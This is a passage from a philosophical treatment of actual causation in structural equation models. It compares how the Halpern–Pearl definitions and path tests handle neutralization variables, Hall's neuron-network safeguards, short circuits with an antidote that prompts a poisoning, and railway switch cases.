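| Modified (2015) | part of a cause | no | part of a cause | yes |

Some people will welcome this result. The enriched model supports the judgment that Victim survived because Assassin held back and not because of the antidote. No test on the smaller model could support that judgment.

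Others will object that the witness changes the reason for N = 0. No neutralization takes place in the story because the coffee is harmless, but when we add poison and hold N at 0, none takes place because the antidote fails. Hitchcock discussed a similar difficulty in a case of late preemption, where Assassin gives Victim a fast poison, Badgirl gives a slow one, and Victim dies before the slow poison can work. One can add a variable for the bodily processes through which the slow poison kills, but its value 0 does not distinguish between processes that fail to occur because Victim is healthy and those that fail to occur because Victim is already dead. Hitchcock also thought the variable too sophisticated, since the story never mentions such processes and ordinary people know nothing about them. He did not regard either objection as decisive.

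The charge of oversophistication is weaker against N, because Hitchcock says in the coffee story that the antidote would have neutralized the poison. The value 0 is still ambiguous. But a critic who rejects the setting with poison, antidote and no reaction must also give up the 2005 definition's reason for excluding the antidote as a cause. That definition excludes the antidote by returning N to 0 while the coffee contains both poison and antidote, which is the same setting that makes the restraint a cause. The permissive path test avoids this problem because it excludes the antidote as soon as N changes.

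On Halpern and Hitchcock's normality account, the restraint is not a cause. The account adds a requirement to the 2005 definition that the witness be at least as normal as what actually happened. In the three-variable model, the witness for the restraint contains poison and no antidote. They assume that people typically add neither to coffee, so the witness is less typical than the actual situation in having poison and more typical in having no antidote. They treat the two situations as incomparable, so the restraint fails the requirement, as does the antidote. They do not find the verdict on the restraint especially counterintuitive.

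Combining their account with the enriched model would not change that verdict. The witness in which the antidote fails is less normal than the actual situation, because it contains an atypical poisoning and a reaction that doesn't take its usual course, and nothing more typical offsets them. Removing the antidote as well gives another witness, but it is again incomparable with the actual situation. The two approaches agree about the antidote but disagree about Assassin.

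Halpern's discussion contains both sides of this disagreement. He writes that most people do not view Assassin's failure to add poison as a cause of survival, and wonders whether they would feel differently in a world where poisoning was common. He then recommends the neutralization variable as arguably the better solution and checks that the antidote is no longer a cause, but he does not mention that his equations make Assassin's restraint a cause. Unlike Blanchard and Schaffer, he keeps normality, which he still wants for grading causes and explaining judgments about voting. He also notes that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality.

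### The same model represents late preemption

McDonald also uses the enriched model for late preemption, where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window and Suzy's arrives first. Let N be 1 if Billy's rock hits the window. This happens only if Billy throws (Y = 1) and Suzy doesn't (X = 0), so N := min(1 − X, Y). The window shatters if Suzy throws or Billy's rock hits it.

Halpern and Pearl's model of this story also has a variable, SH, for whether Suzy's rock hits. McDonald notes that we can leave it out, because her rock hits if and only if she throws, and her throw affects the window only through that hit. Replacing SH with S in Halpern and Pearl's equations gives McDonald's model.

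| Actual value | The coffee | The window, when Suzy's rock arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Assassin adds no poison | Suzy throws |
| Y = 1 | Bodyguard adds the antidote | Billy throws |
| N = 0 | The antidote neutralizes no poison | Billy's rock does not hit the window |
| Z = 1 | Victim survives | The window shatters |

This match is the best evidence that N is not added just to save a theory. Late preemption needs the same kind of extra variable, and, as noted earlier, nobody concludes from that that causation involves norms. Like Billy's late rock, the antidote would have worked if something else had not already made it unnecessary. Hitchcock drew the same comparison in 2007, although his treatment relied on defaults. He called Badgirl's slow poison a "bogus overdeterminer" of the death, much as the antidote was of the survival.

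Halpern and Hitchcock note that the model also matches a case of early preemption. An assassin poisons a drink, and a backup is ready to poison it if the assassin doesn't. If X stands for the assassin's poisoning, Y for the backup's readiness, N for the backup's poisoning and Z for the death, the equations are again the same. The antidote fails to be a cause for the same reason that the backup's readiness does.

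### Whether a new isomorphic pair has appeared

In the enriched model, the verdicts on Y agree. Billy's late throw did not break the window, and the unneeded antidote did not save Victim. The verdicts on X may not agree, because Suzy's throw is plainly a cause and its counterpart is Assassin's restraint. Any test that uses only the variables, equations and actual values must count both as causes or neither. If the restraint is not a cause, adding N has removed the conflict over Y but created one over X.

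The new conflict is weaker than the old one. Hardly anyone thinks the antidote saved Victim, but it is not odd to say that Victim is alive because Assassin had a change of heart.

A supporter of the enriched model can also reply that Assassin's restraint is an omission, and that omissions raise a separate problem. McDonald makes this reply, setting aside the dispute about omissions and noting that Blanchard and Schaffer use a separate principle for them. The reply has some merit because doubts about the restraint do not depend on the antidote. Suppose that Bodyguard adds nothing to the coffee. Victim would then have died if Assassin had added the poison, so the restraint is a but-for cause of survival, and every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts it as a cause. Someone who denies that it is a cause already disagrees with those definitions in a case with no antidote, where the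 question of N does not arise.

Replacing the omission with an action supports the same conclusion. Suppose that Assassin is determined to poison the coffee, but a cook takes the poison away first. Let X be 1 if the cook takes it and 0 if Assassin pours it in, and keep the rest of the model the same. The equations and actual values do not change, yet it is much more natural to say that the cook's action prevented Victim's death than that Assassin's restraint did. Some hesitation may remain, because the antidote would have saved Victim anyway. Hitchcock allows for this hesitation. He treats cases where one safeguard forestalls another like early preemption, unless the second safeguard's failure is too remote a possibility to take seriously.

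How the separate treatment of omissions would go is a matter of dispute. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish four positions in the literature, and each has a different consequence for Assassin:

- Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes. The restraint is then not a cause, and what separates it from Suzy's throw is the difference between an event and an absence.
- David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count omissions as genuine causes. The restraint is then a cause, as Suzy's throw is, and no conflict remains.
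- Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary causal status, which the restraint would share.
- Sarah McGrath makes the status of an omission depend on what the person was supposed to do. Assassin was not supposed to poison anyone, so the restraint would presumably not count.

Only McGrath's position explicitly reintroduces norms. Beebee and Moore's position requires knowing which values represent events and which represent absences. The bare model doesn't include this information, and the distinction is hard to draw. Halpern and Hitchcock, for example, ask whether someone who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or has merely not breathed. Similarly, one could describe Assassin as putting the vial back in a pocket rather than as not using the poison.

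Lewis and Schaffer's position does not require this information, but it implies that there are many causes. If ten people could have poisoned the coffee and none did, survival depends on each person's restraint when N is held at 0, so all ten restraints are causes. Removing N would not avoid this result, because each restraint is a but-for cause when there is no antidote.

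## A guard with no intruder

The neutralization variable stops the antidote from counting as a cause by representing a step that never took place. Ned Hall's cases from 2007 already contain an intermediate variable and still produce the unwanted verdict, which is evidence against the idea that the three-variable model was simply too small and that any variable between the antidote and the survival would have helped.

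Hall called them cases of non-existent threats. One night the police catch a thief near a house, and thanks to them the family inside sleeps peacefully. On another night the police are out as usual, but no thief is nearby. They would have stopped one, so they still safeguard the family, but it seems wrong to say they caused the family to sleep well. McDonald accepts both verdicts and distinguishes active protectors from mere safeguards.

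### Hall's network

Hall presented such cases as neuron diagrams, which Lewis also used. Gallow (2018) explains the conventions in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*. Each circle is an idealized neuron that either fires or stays dormant at a set time. An arrow is a stimulating connection, so if the neuron at its tail fires, the one at its head fires too unless something interferes. A line that ends in a small circle is an inhibiting connection, so if the neuron at its base fires, the one at its head definitely does not.

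Hall's diagram has five neurons. A stimulates E, and B stimulates D. C inhibits D, and D inhibits E. If D fires, it stops E from firing, so D is a threat to E. B would set off the threat, and C guards against it. With 1 for firing and 0 for staying dormant, the equations are:

E := A(1 − D), D := B(1 − C)

A product of 0s and 1s is 1 only if every factor is 1, so E fires only if A fires and D does not. To apply the equations to the street, let A be 1 if the family goes to bed, B if a thief comes, C if the police are on patrol, D if there is a break-in, and E if the family sleeps peacefully.

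| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief comes and the police catch him | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No thief comes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the first night, the patrol is a but-for cause of the family's sleep, because without it there would have been a break-in and the family would not have slept. The dispute over whether prevention is causation does not affect the contrast between the nights, because the police prevent nothing on the second night.

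### Why the break-in variable does not help

On the second night, the patrol fails both the but-for test and the strict path test. The only path from C to E runs through D, not B, so the strict path test holds B at its actual value of 0. With no thief, there is no break-in whether or not the police are out.

The permissive path test allows B to change. If we set B to 1, a thief comes, but the police are there and no break-in occurs. D stays at 0 and E stays at 1, so every variable on the path keeps its actual value. If we then remove the police, there is a break-in and the family wakes, so the patrol passes the test. Hall objected to this kind of verdict.

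The 2005 definition also counts the patrol as a cause. Its witness puts B in the group Q and sets it to 1. Without the police the family does not sleep, so clause (a) holds. With the police the family sleeps, even if we return B or D or both to 0, so clause (b) holds. Under the 2015 definition the patrol is part of a cause, together with the absence of a thief.

In the rock-throwing story, clause (b) ruled out Billy's late throw by returning the variable for his rock's hit to its actual value. The same step doesn't work here, because setting D back to 0 only removes a break-in, which helps the family sleep.

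Renaming the values shows which other story has this structure. Let X be 1 if there is no thief, Y be 1 if the police are on patrol, M be 1 if there is no break-in, and Z be 1 if the family sleeps. Then X = 1 − B, Y = C, M = 1 − D and Z = E, and the second night becomes:

A = 1, X = 1, Y = 1, M := max(X, Y), Z := min(A, M)

This is symmetric overdetermination with an extra step. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a window at the same time, and an alarm, if switched on, sounds when the window shatters. Let A be 1 if the alarm is on, X if Suzy throws, Y if Billy throws, M if the window shatters and Z if the alarm sounds. The equations and actual values are the same as in the patrol case. Anyone who thinks Billy's throw helped break the window will presumably think it also helped set off the alarm. Billy's throw corresponds to the patrol on the quiet night, so a test that uses only the model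 must count both as causes or neither.

Gallow reports that Hall used the same kind of recoding to compare early preemption with a "short circuit", in which one neuron both sets off a threat and blocks it. If 1 stands for firing in some neurons and for staying dormant in others, the two networks have isomorphic equations. Hall's theory therefore adds a distinction between default and deviant states. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, replied to Hall's critique and presented counterexamples to the new theory.

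### Adding an arrest

The break-in variable cannot tell a night on which the police stop a thief from a night on which no thief comes, because D is 0 on both. A variable for an arrest can. Let N be 1 if the police arrest a thief:

N := BC, D := B(1 − N), E := A(1 − D)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives D = B(1 − BC), which equals B(1 − C) when B and C are 0 or 1. So the new model is a conservative extension of Hall's.

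With no thief, N is 0. The path from C to E now runs through N and D. While B is 0, nothing on this path depends on the patrol. If we set B to 1, the police make an arrest and N changes to 1, which violates clause (i) of the permissive path test. The patrol is no longer a cause under the 2005 definition either, for the same reason the antidote wasn't. If we add a thief and return N to 0, the break-in goes ahead even though the police are out. On the night a thief does come, the patrol is still a but-for cause, as it should be.

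The new variable also has the same side effect as in the coffee story. With N held at 0, adding a thief leads to a break-in, so the thief's absence passes the strict path test. This verdict seems easier to accept than the one on Assassin's restraint, since it is natural to say that the family slept well because no thief came.

McDonald says that a variable fully mediates between others if it replaces the earlier ones in the equation for the later one. D fully mediates because E no longer depends on B or C once we know whether there was a break-in. A variable partially mediates if an earlier variable remains beside it in the equation. N partially mediates because the equation for D contains B as well as N. Even if we know that there was no arrest, we still need to know whether a thief came to know whether there was a break-in. McDonald holds that a model can safely omit fully mediating variables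 but is not apt if it omits a partially mediating one.

### Hall's objection to model-relative answers

Under the 2005 definition, the patrol on the quiet night is a cause relative to Hall's model but not relative to the model with N. Someone who thinks causal claims hold only relative to a model could accept both statements. Hall was not persuaded by this kind of answer.

An example of Hall's, which Halpern simplifies, shows why. Two processes run side by side without affecting each other. In Halpern's illustration, Alice finds out whether Betty prefers the Democrats, and David finds out the same about Edward. Each report determines what officials record for that voter, and both reports are "Democrat". A modeller then replaces the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree. Alice's report can be recovered from this variable and David's report, so the new model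 still gives the right record for Betty in every case. But it makes Betty's record depend on David's report, which therefore counts as a cause of it. Hall called this result "plainly silly" and thought that making it relative to a model didn't make it look any better.

Halpern agrees that the result is silly if the first description is accurate, but thinks a different story would justify it. Suppose nobody speaks to Betty. Xavier speaks to Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward have the same preference. Officials combine this with David's report to work out Betty's preference. Then it is reasonable to call David's report a cause of Betty's record.

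This defence works because the two models describe different ways of collecting the information. It does not carry over directly to the patrol, since the models with and without N describe the same quiet night. Preferring the larger model only because it gives the verdict we want would be ad hoc, but in the street story there is a better reason to prefer it. Police prevent break-ins by arresting thieves, and a witness could report whether they arrested anyone that night without any view about causation. As with the antidote, a supporter still has to explain why the window story needs no variable for whether Billy's rock is the only one to hit.

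### What N could stand for in a network of neurons

Hall's diagram makes it harder to argue for N. Its model has a variable for every neuron, and no neuron corresponds to an arrest. Gallow treats neuron networks as the reality that models have to represent, and assumes that a model with one variable for each neuron is correct. On that assumption, Hall's equations leave out nothing that a correct model needs, so one can't reply that the diagram is only a sketch that omits events a fuller description would include.

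McDonald replies to Hall that any model representing a safeguard and the threat it guards against can be given another variable for "whether the prevention – whatever it is – occurs or not". In the network, this variable, N, would be 1 if the signals from B and C both reach D and C's signal cancels B's. The equations would then be the same as those for the arrest.

The cancellation is not the only event that one might add at D. If the connections are physical, C's signal has to reach D, which gives a variable S := C, with D := B(1 − S). One might also suppose that D adds up its inputs, so that a signal from B raises its charge by one unit and a signal from C lowers it by one. Then there is a variable V := B − C, and D fires only if V is 1. These variables, built here as illustrations, affect the verdict on C differently when B does not fire:

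| Variable between C and E | Equation | Effect of setting B to 1 | Is C's firing a cause on the permissive path test? | Is it a cause under the 2005 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D alone, as in Hall's model | D := B(1 − C) | D stays at 0 | yes | yes |
| Arrival of C's signal | S := C | S stays at 1 | yes | yes |
| Charge at D | V := B − C | V rises from −1 to 0 | no | yes |
| Cancellation of B's signal | N := BC | N rises from 0 to 1 | no | no |

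A physical description might well include the charge at D, and including it removes the unwanted cause on the permissive path test. But it doesn't separate the guard from the rocks. In terms of X and Y, V equals 1 − (X + Y), and for the window X + Y is the number of rocks that hit. Adding that number to the window story stops Billy's throw from passing the permissive path test too, because the number falls from two to one when Suzy's throw is removed. The 2005 definition still counts both the unwanted cause and Billy's throw as causes, since returning V to −1 keeps D from firing, and returning the number of rocks to two still breaks the window. Adding physical detail is therefore not enough to separate the two stories. The added variable has to represent the cancellation itself, and the model of the window must leave out that variable's counterpart.

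The cancellation probably does not meet McDonald's own conditions on variables. McDonald requires different variables to represent distinct events that are logically and conceptually independent. C's signal cannot cancel B's unless both neurons fire, so N = 1 rules out B = 0 as a matter of meaning. "The police arrest the thief" has the same problem, but that event can be redescribed as someone being led away in handcuffs, which could happen on a night with no thief, for example by mistake. The diagram allows no such redescription, because it shows only whether D fires, not what else happens there.

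McDonald's principle requires a model to include every event that would be represented by a partially mediating variable. If the network contains no event of cancellation, the principle does not require N, and Hall's model remains apt as far as this principle goes. The claim that a variable for prevention can always be added thus relies on a broad view of what counts as an event. McDonald takes such a view, on which an event is an object's having a property, possibly a negative one, during some period. But a view broad enough to count a cancellation at D as an event may also count Billy's rock being the only one to hit.

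Halpern would allow N for a different reason. In an example of Wolfgang Spohn's, a bulb lights if a switch is turned left and there is a battery at the left terminal, or if the switch is turned right and there is a battery at the right terminal. Both batteries are in place and the switch is turned right. The 2005 definition counts the left battery as a cause of the light, because the light would depend on it if the switch were turned left. Halpern avoids this result by adding a variable for each of the two ways the bulb can light. No part of the circuit corresponds to these variables, which Halpern calls "structuring" variables because they help a modeller organize the story.

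The modeller must be able to intervene on these variables, as on any added variable, so their values cannot simply be defined by the values of the others. In the circuit, setting a route's variable to 0 when its switch and battery are in place might correspond to a faulty connection. In Hall's network, setting N to 0 while B and C both fire would correspond to a fault in the inhibiting connection from C to D. Such a fault breaks the rule that an inhibited neuron never fires, but that alone is no objection, because every intervention on a dependent variable overrides its equation.

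This permits a modeller to use N but does not require it. Halpern regards the choice of model as partly subjective, which is acceptable if causal claims are relative to models. It is less useful to McDonald, who wants an objective condition on apt models, and it is open to Hall's complaint again. If nothing in the network corresponds to N, whether C's firing caused E to fire depends on how someone chose to describe the network.

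We can change Hall's network by replacing the inhibiting connection from C to D with a new neuron, N, which inhibits D and fires only if B and C both fire. If we allow enough time for the extra step, the model with one variable per neuron has the equations for the arrest, so C's firing is not a cause of E's firing when B is dormant. In the corresponding model of Hall's original network, it is a cause under the 2005 definition. Yet the two networks seem alike in this respect, because in both, C guards against a threat that never arises.

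A supporter of extra variables can explain the agreement by saying that signals could cancel in both networks, at a separate neuron in one and at D in the other. When people look at Hall's diagram, they may well imagine signals meeting at D, regardless of how much of the network is real under the rules. Hall can explain the agreement without a cancellation, because B stays dormant in both networks, and a neuron remains dormant unless something stimulates it.

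## An antidote that prompts a poisoning, compared with a throw that has a backup

The unneeded safeguards in the cases so far faced no threat, but in Hall's short circuits the safeguard blocks a threat that it brought about. In an example McDonald takes from Blanchard and Schaffer, Bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into Victim's coffee. Assassin, who is obliged to poison the coffee but doesn't want to kill anyone, sees the spill and adds the poison because doing so is now safe. The antidote neutralizes the poison, and Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Without the antidote, Assassin would not have poisoned the coffee.

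Many people deny that this antidote caused Victim to survive, because the poison it counteracted would not have been given without it. Yet the story has the same causal model as early preemption, where Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy would have thrown if she had not. Hardly anyone doubts that Suzy's throw caused the window to shatter.

In Hitchcock's version of the antidote story, an assistant bodyguard who wants a promotion puts antidote in the coffee. A friend, Buddy, waits until the antidote is in and then adds poison, so that the assistant seems to have foiled an assassination. Hitchcock named the story "Counterexample to Hitchcock" because it is a counterexample to the strict path test, and he credits Michael McDermott and Gunnar Björnsson with similar examples.

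### One model for both stories

In the window story, let X be 1 if Suzy throws, Y be 1 if Billy throws, and Z be 1 if the window shatters. In the coffee story, X = 1 now means that Bodyguard adds antidote, Y = 1 that Assassin adds no poison, and Z = 1 that Victim survives. The model is:

X = 1, Y := 1 − X, Z := max(X, Y)

| X | Y | Z | The window | The coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Only Suzy throws, and it shatters (actual) | Antidote and poison: Victim survives (actual) |
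| 0 | 1 | 1 | Only Billy throws, and it shatters | No antidote, no poison: Victim survives |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both throw, and it shatters | Antidote, no poison: Victim survives |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither throws, and it stays whole | Poison, no antidote: Victim dies |

The match pairs Billy's holding back with Assassin's poisoning, since both are Y = 0. This is easy to miss in Hitchcock's notation, where A stands for the antidote, B for the poison and D for death:

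A = 1, B = A, D = min(1 − A, B)

Renaming A as X and setting Y = 1 − B and Z = 1 − D gives the model above.

One can build a short circuit out of neurons in the same way. Take Hall's network with a guard and add a connection by which C stimulates B:

B := C, D := B(1 − C), E := A(1 − D)

D now stays dormant whether or not C fires, because C's firing sets off the threat and also blocks it. If A fires, E equals max(C, 1 − B), so C, 1 − B and E correspond to X, Y and Z.

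The tests therefore give the antidote the same verdicts as Suzy's throw. It is not a but-for cause, because setting X to 0 makes Y equal to 1 and leaves Z at 1. But with Y held at 0, setting X to 0 makes Z equal to 0. In the coffee example, this is the setting where Assassin adds poison even though there is no antidote. So the antidote passes both path tests, and that setting is a witness under the 2005 and 2015 definitions.

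The strict path test, which one could fall back on with the two simultaneous rocks, does not help here. The conflict also remains when both outcomes are survivals. Suppose someone has already poisoned the coffee, Bodyguard adds antidote, and an assistant would have added it if Bodyguard had not. If Y stands for the assistant's antidote, the model is again the same, and it is natural to say that Bodyguard's antidote saved Victim. The conflict therefore does not arise from comparing a broken window with a survival.

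The strict path test did give the right verdict on the boulder that makes a hiker duck, where one event also produces both a threat and its remedy. The boulder threatens the hiker directly and the remedy is the hiker's reaction, so holding that reaction fixed keeps the hiker safe. The antidote protects Victim directly but prompts Assassin to add poison, so holding Assassin's reaction fixed makes Victim's life depend on the antidote. Hitchcock gives the same informal diagnosis of the antidote case and of a coffee version of the boulder story, in which a poisoning prompts Bodyguard to add antidote. He says the supposed cause in both "gives with one hand and takes away with the other", whereas in genuine prevention the threat is independent of whatever counters it.

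Whether the threat is independent of the antidote seems to matter. If Assassin were going to poison the coffee anyway, Y would be an independent variable with the value 0, and the antidote would be a but-for cause of survival. If Y = 0 is replaced with Y := 1 − X, so that the poisoning depends on the antidote, many people no longer call the antidote a cause, although the poison and the antidote react in the coffee exactly as before. The same replacement in the window story turns Billy from a bystander into a backup, but Suzy's throw remains a cause.

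### Adding neutralization

The neutralization variable stopped the unneeded antidote from counting as a cause, so it is natural to try it here. With N for neutralization as before, McDonald's enriched model is:

X = 1, Y := 1 − X, N := min(X, 1 − Y), Z := max(N, Y)

The equations for N and Z are the earlier ones with X and Y swapped, because X now stands for the antidote. Substituting the equation for N into the equation for Z gives max(X, Y) again, so the enriched model is a conservative extension of the smaller one.

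It no longer matches the ordinary backup story. The obvious variable to add there is H, for whether Suzy's rock hits the window:

X = 1, Y := 1 − X, H := X, Z := max(H, Y)

If Billy threw as well, Suzy's rock would still hit. If Assassin added no poison, the antidote would have nothing to neutralize. So setting Y to 1 while X is 1 leaves H at 1 but changes N to 0.

The antidote is still a cause. On the path from X through N to Z, the only variable to hold fixed is Y. With Y held at 0, setting X to 0 makes N 0, so Z is 0 and Victim dies. The antidote therefore passes both the strict and permissive path tests. Holding Y at 0 is also a witness under both Halpern–Pearl definitions.

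N shows whether the antidote neutralized any poison. In the story without poison, any setting that made the antidote matter changed N from 0 to 1. Here N is already 1, because the antidote did neutralize poison. People's doubts about the antidote concern why the poison was there, which the smaller model represented with the equation Y := 1 − X.

### Blaming the test

According to McDonald, Blanchard and Schaffer defend the extra variable because it represents a way for the antidote to kill Victim. If we set N to 0, so the antidote doesn't work, Z equals Y, which equals 1 − X. Victim then dies if Bodyguard adds antidote, because Assassin adds poison, and lives if Bodyguard does not. They argue that this possibility makes it seem wrong to say the antidote caused the survival. They also suggest that if the antidote still passes the test in the enriched model, the test may be at fault. Since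 the coffee story and the ordinary backup story no longer share a model, an amended test could give the right verdict on each.

This explanation of the intuition applies equally to Suzy's throw. If we set H to 0 in the backup story, so that her rock misses, Z again equals 1 − X. The window stays whole if she throws, because Billy stands down, and shatters if she doesn't. Her throw would then have protected the window, just as Bodyguard's act would have killed Victim if the antidote had failed. Yet nobody concludes that her throw, which did hit, was not a cause of the shattering. So the fact that Bodyguard's act could have killed Victim doesn't by itself explain why people deny that it was a cause of the survival.

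The proposal to amend the test faces a different difficulty, because another rock-throwing story, invented here as an illustration, has the enriched equations. Billy's rock is much heavier than Suzy's, and the children stand so that their rocks would meet in front of the window. If both threw, Billy's rock would knock Suzy's aside and break the window. Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. She throws, he holds back, and her rock shatters the window.

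As before, X and Y stand for the two throws. N stands for whether Suzy's rock hits the window, and Z for whether the window shatters. Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not, so Y := 1 − X. Her rock hits exactly when she throws and he does not, so N := min(X, 1 − Y). The window shatters if her rock hits or Billy throws, so Z := max(N, Y).

| X | Y | N | Z | The rocks | The coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
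| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Suzy's rock hits and breaks the window (actual) | The antidote neutralizes the poison: Victim survives (actual) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Billy's rock breaks the window | No antidote, no poison: Victim survives |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Billy's rock knocks Suzy's aside and breaks the window | Antidote, no poison: Victim survives |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No rock, and the window stays whole | Poison, no antidote: Victim dies |

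Interventions on N also have matching effects in the two stories. In the actual situation, setting N to 0 makes Suzy's rock go astray and leaves the window whole in one story, and makes the antidote fail and Victim die in the other. Setting N to 1 guarantees that the window breaks in the first story and that Victim survives in the second.

The two models are isomorphic, so any test that uses only variables, equations and actual values must give the same result for the antidote and Suzy's throw. If an amended test doesn't count the antidote as a cause in the enriched model, it can't count her throw as a cause in this one. But her throw seems as clear a cause here as in the ordinary backup story, since Billy's rock never left his hand and so knocked nothing aside.

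### Adding the collision

A defender of extra variables can reply that the model of the rocks is now the impoverished one, because it leaves out whether the rocks collide. Let K be 1 if they do:

K := min(X, Y), N := min(X, 1 − K)

K, which represents whether the rocks collide, partially mediates between X and N, because X remains in the equation for N. A collision is clearly an event, so McDonald's principle requires a variable for it. The coffee story seems to have no counterpart to K. If K is set to 0 while both children throw, the rocks miss each other and Suzy's rock hits the window. The corresponding setting in the coffee story would have the antidote neutralize poison that isn't there. With K in only one of the models, the two are no longer isomorphic.

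This reply leaves room for a test that separates the stories, but such a test would be strange, because Suzy's throw would have to fail it in the model without K and pass it once K is included. K represents one way her rock might have failed to reach the window. It is hard to see why including an obstacle that never arose should turn her throw into a cause.

The story can also be rebuilt as a network of neurons, with no colliding rocks. Neuron X stimulates N and inhibits Y, Y inhibits N, and N and Y each stimulate Z. A further neuron fires and would make Y fire if X did not prevent it. With suitable delays between the neurons, and taking the further neuron's firing for granted, a model with one variable per neuron has the enriched equations. X, N and Z fire, and Y stays dormant. X's firing seems a clear cause of Z's firing, and the inhibiting connection from Y to N plays no part in it. The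 only variable left to add is one for whether signals cancel at N, which reopens the dispute over whether such a cancellation is a separate event.

McDonald concedes that the enriched model doesn't by itself solve the problem for someone committed to the verdict that the antidote is not a cause. For them, a solution still depends on finding the right test, and theories that add a normative element keep an advantage. McDonald adds that this kind of case seems to be the only reason to prefer Gallow's theory, which has such an element.

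### Accepting the antidote as a cause

The conflict disappears if the antidote is a cause, a view McDonald is sympathetic to. The enriched equations are true of the story only if Bodyguard adds enough of the right antidote to neutralize whatever poison Assassin adds. The full causal claim is therefore that adding enough of the right antidote to neutralize Assassin's poison caused Victim to survive. McDonald writes that this claim "doesn't seem so wrong".

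The antidote is a but-for cause of the neutralization, since there would have been no neutralization without it. The neutralization is in turn a but-for cause of the survival, since Victim would have died if it had failed. By Lewis's test, this chain of dependence makes the antidote a cause of the survival. But someone who has already rejected that test because of the boulder can accept both steps and still deny that the antidote caused the survival.

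Supporters of this view also need to explain why so many people resist it. Blanchard and Schaffer point to the role of causal judgments in assigning responsibility. Saying that Bodyguard's antidote caused Victim to survive would normally give Bodyguard credit. But Bodyguard deserves no credit here, because the antidote also caused the only threat to Victim's life. People may therefore reject the causal claim when they object only to the praise.

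This may be part of the explanation, particularly in Hitchcock's version, where the assistant is trying to win undeserved credit. It works less well for the version in which Bodyguard spills the antidote by accident. Suppose Assassin has poisoned the coffee for independent reasons and Bodyguard then accidentally spills antidote into it. Bodyguard deserves no praise, but it is still natural to say that the spill saved Victim's life. A lack of credit does not normally make people deny causation. Credit also does not apply to a short circuit among neurons, so if the intuition persists there, it must have another source.

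McDonald cites Beckers and Vennekens as agreeing that the antidote is a cause, but in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* they conclude that it is not. They count an event as a cause if it produced the effect and its absence would not have produced the same effect. Roughly, an event produces an effect through a chain of events in which each helps bring about the next and none happens too late to contribute. The antidote produced Victim's survival by neutralizing the poison, but its absence would also have produced survival, because Assassin would have held back. They say the antidote only determined how Victim survived and call it "nothing but a switch".

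Beckers and Vennekens accept that, by the same reasoning, Suzy's throw is not a cause if Billy is certain to hit the window. They count a throw with a backup as a cause only if the model leaves open whether the backup would have succeeded, for example by including Billy's accuracy as a variable without fixing its value. On their account, the two stories differ in how reliable the alternative is, since a child may miss a window but unpoisoned coffee is safe to drink. They suggest that people who see the antidote as a cause may find a perfectly reliable alternative unrealistic.

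Reliability may well affect people's judgments, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. If Billy were replaced with a machine that never misses and that fires only if Suzy does not throw, the window would be as certain to shatter without her throw as Victim is to survive without the antidote. Her rock would still be what broke the window, and most people would presumably still call her throw a cause.

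Beckers and Vennekens do sometimes count the antidote as a cause of survival in the story where nobody adds poison, even though it is unneeded there. Their verdict depends on the order of events. If Assassin gives up the plan first, the coffee is no longer potentially lethal by the time Bodyguard adds the antidote, so the antidote comes too late to be a cause. If Bodyguard adds the antidote first, it makes the coffee safe and is a cause. If the order is unknown, they count both the antidote and Assassin's restraint as causes. They admit that calling the antidote a cause may sound counterintuitive, but they defend it using their general principles.

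People disagree more about the antidote that prompts the poisoning than the argument from isomorphism might suggest. Hitchcock reports that many people, "but by no means all", deny that it is a cause, while some have the opposite intuition and many have no clear intuition. He therefore did not consider the example a decisive objection to the strict path test, though he still wanted to explain why it differs from early preemption. His explanation uses what he calls self-contained networks, which he defines in terms of default and deviant values. It implies that the antidote is not a cause, whereas the strict path test implies that it is. Hitchcock suggests that each captures part of how people think about causation, and that intuitions divide where the two conflict.

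## A railway switch compared with a poisoning that has a backup

Beckers and Vennekens dismissed the antidote that prompts a poisoning as a mere switch. Switch cases have their own literature and go back to a story by Ned Hall. An engineer stands by a switch in the railway tracks as a train approaches. The engineer flips the switch, so the train takes the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train reaches the station. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) specifies that the train arrives exactly when and how it would have without the flip. The question is whether flipping the switch caused the train to arrive.

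Many philosophers think that flipping the switch does not cause the train's arrival. Gallow lists the judgment that a switch is not a cause as one of the widely shared judgments that a theory of causation should fit. Halpern and Pearl report Hall's view that the engineer's action only helps determine how the train arrives.

The counterpart to the railway switch is a case of early preemption. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Backup, who has separate poison, would have poisoned it if Assassin had not. Hardly anyone doubts that Assassin caused Victim's death.

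### One model for both stories

The two stories share this model:

F = 1, L := F, R := 1 − F, T := max(L, R)

| Actual value | The railway | The poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| F = 1 | The engineer flips the switch | Assassin goes ahead |
| L = 1 | The train takes the left track | Assassin's poison is in the coffee |
| R = 0 | The train does not take the right track | Backup's poison is not in the coffee |
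| T = 1 | The train arrives | Victim dies |

F = 1 gets the same verdicts as Suzy's throw when Billy was her backup. It is not a but-for cause, but it passes both path tests and satisfies both Halpern–Pearl definitions, because T equals 0 when R is held at 0 and F is set to 0. In the poisoning, this means that Assassin holds back and Backup fails to step in. On the railway, it means that the engineer leaves the switch alone but the train doesn't travel along the right track. The same reasoning therefore makes Assassin a cause of the death and the engineer a cause of the arrival. Andreas and Günther (2022) object in *Actual Causation* that the strategy such tests use to handle preemption and overdetermination gives the wrong results for switches.

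If the engineer had done nothing, that would also have counted as a cause of the train's arrival. When F is 0, the train goes right, and with L held at 0, its arrival depends on the switch staying where it is. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects that this violates an asymmetry principle. Under that principle, if a variable's value causes an outcome and we change that value and let everything else respond, the new value should not also be a cause of the outcome.

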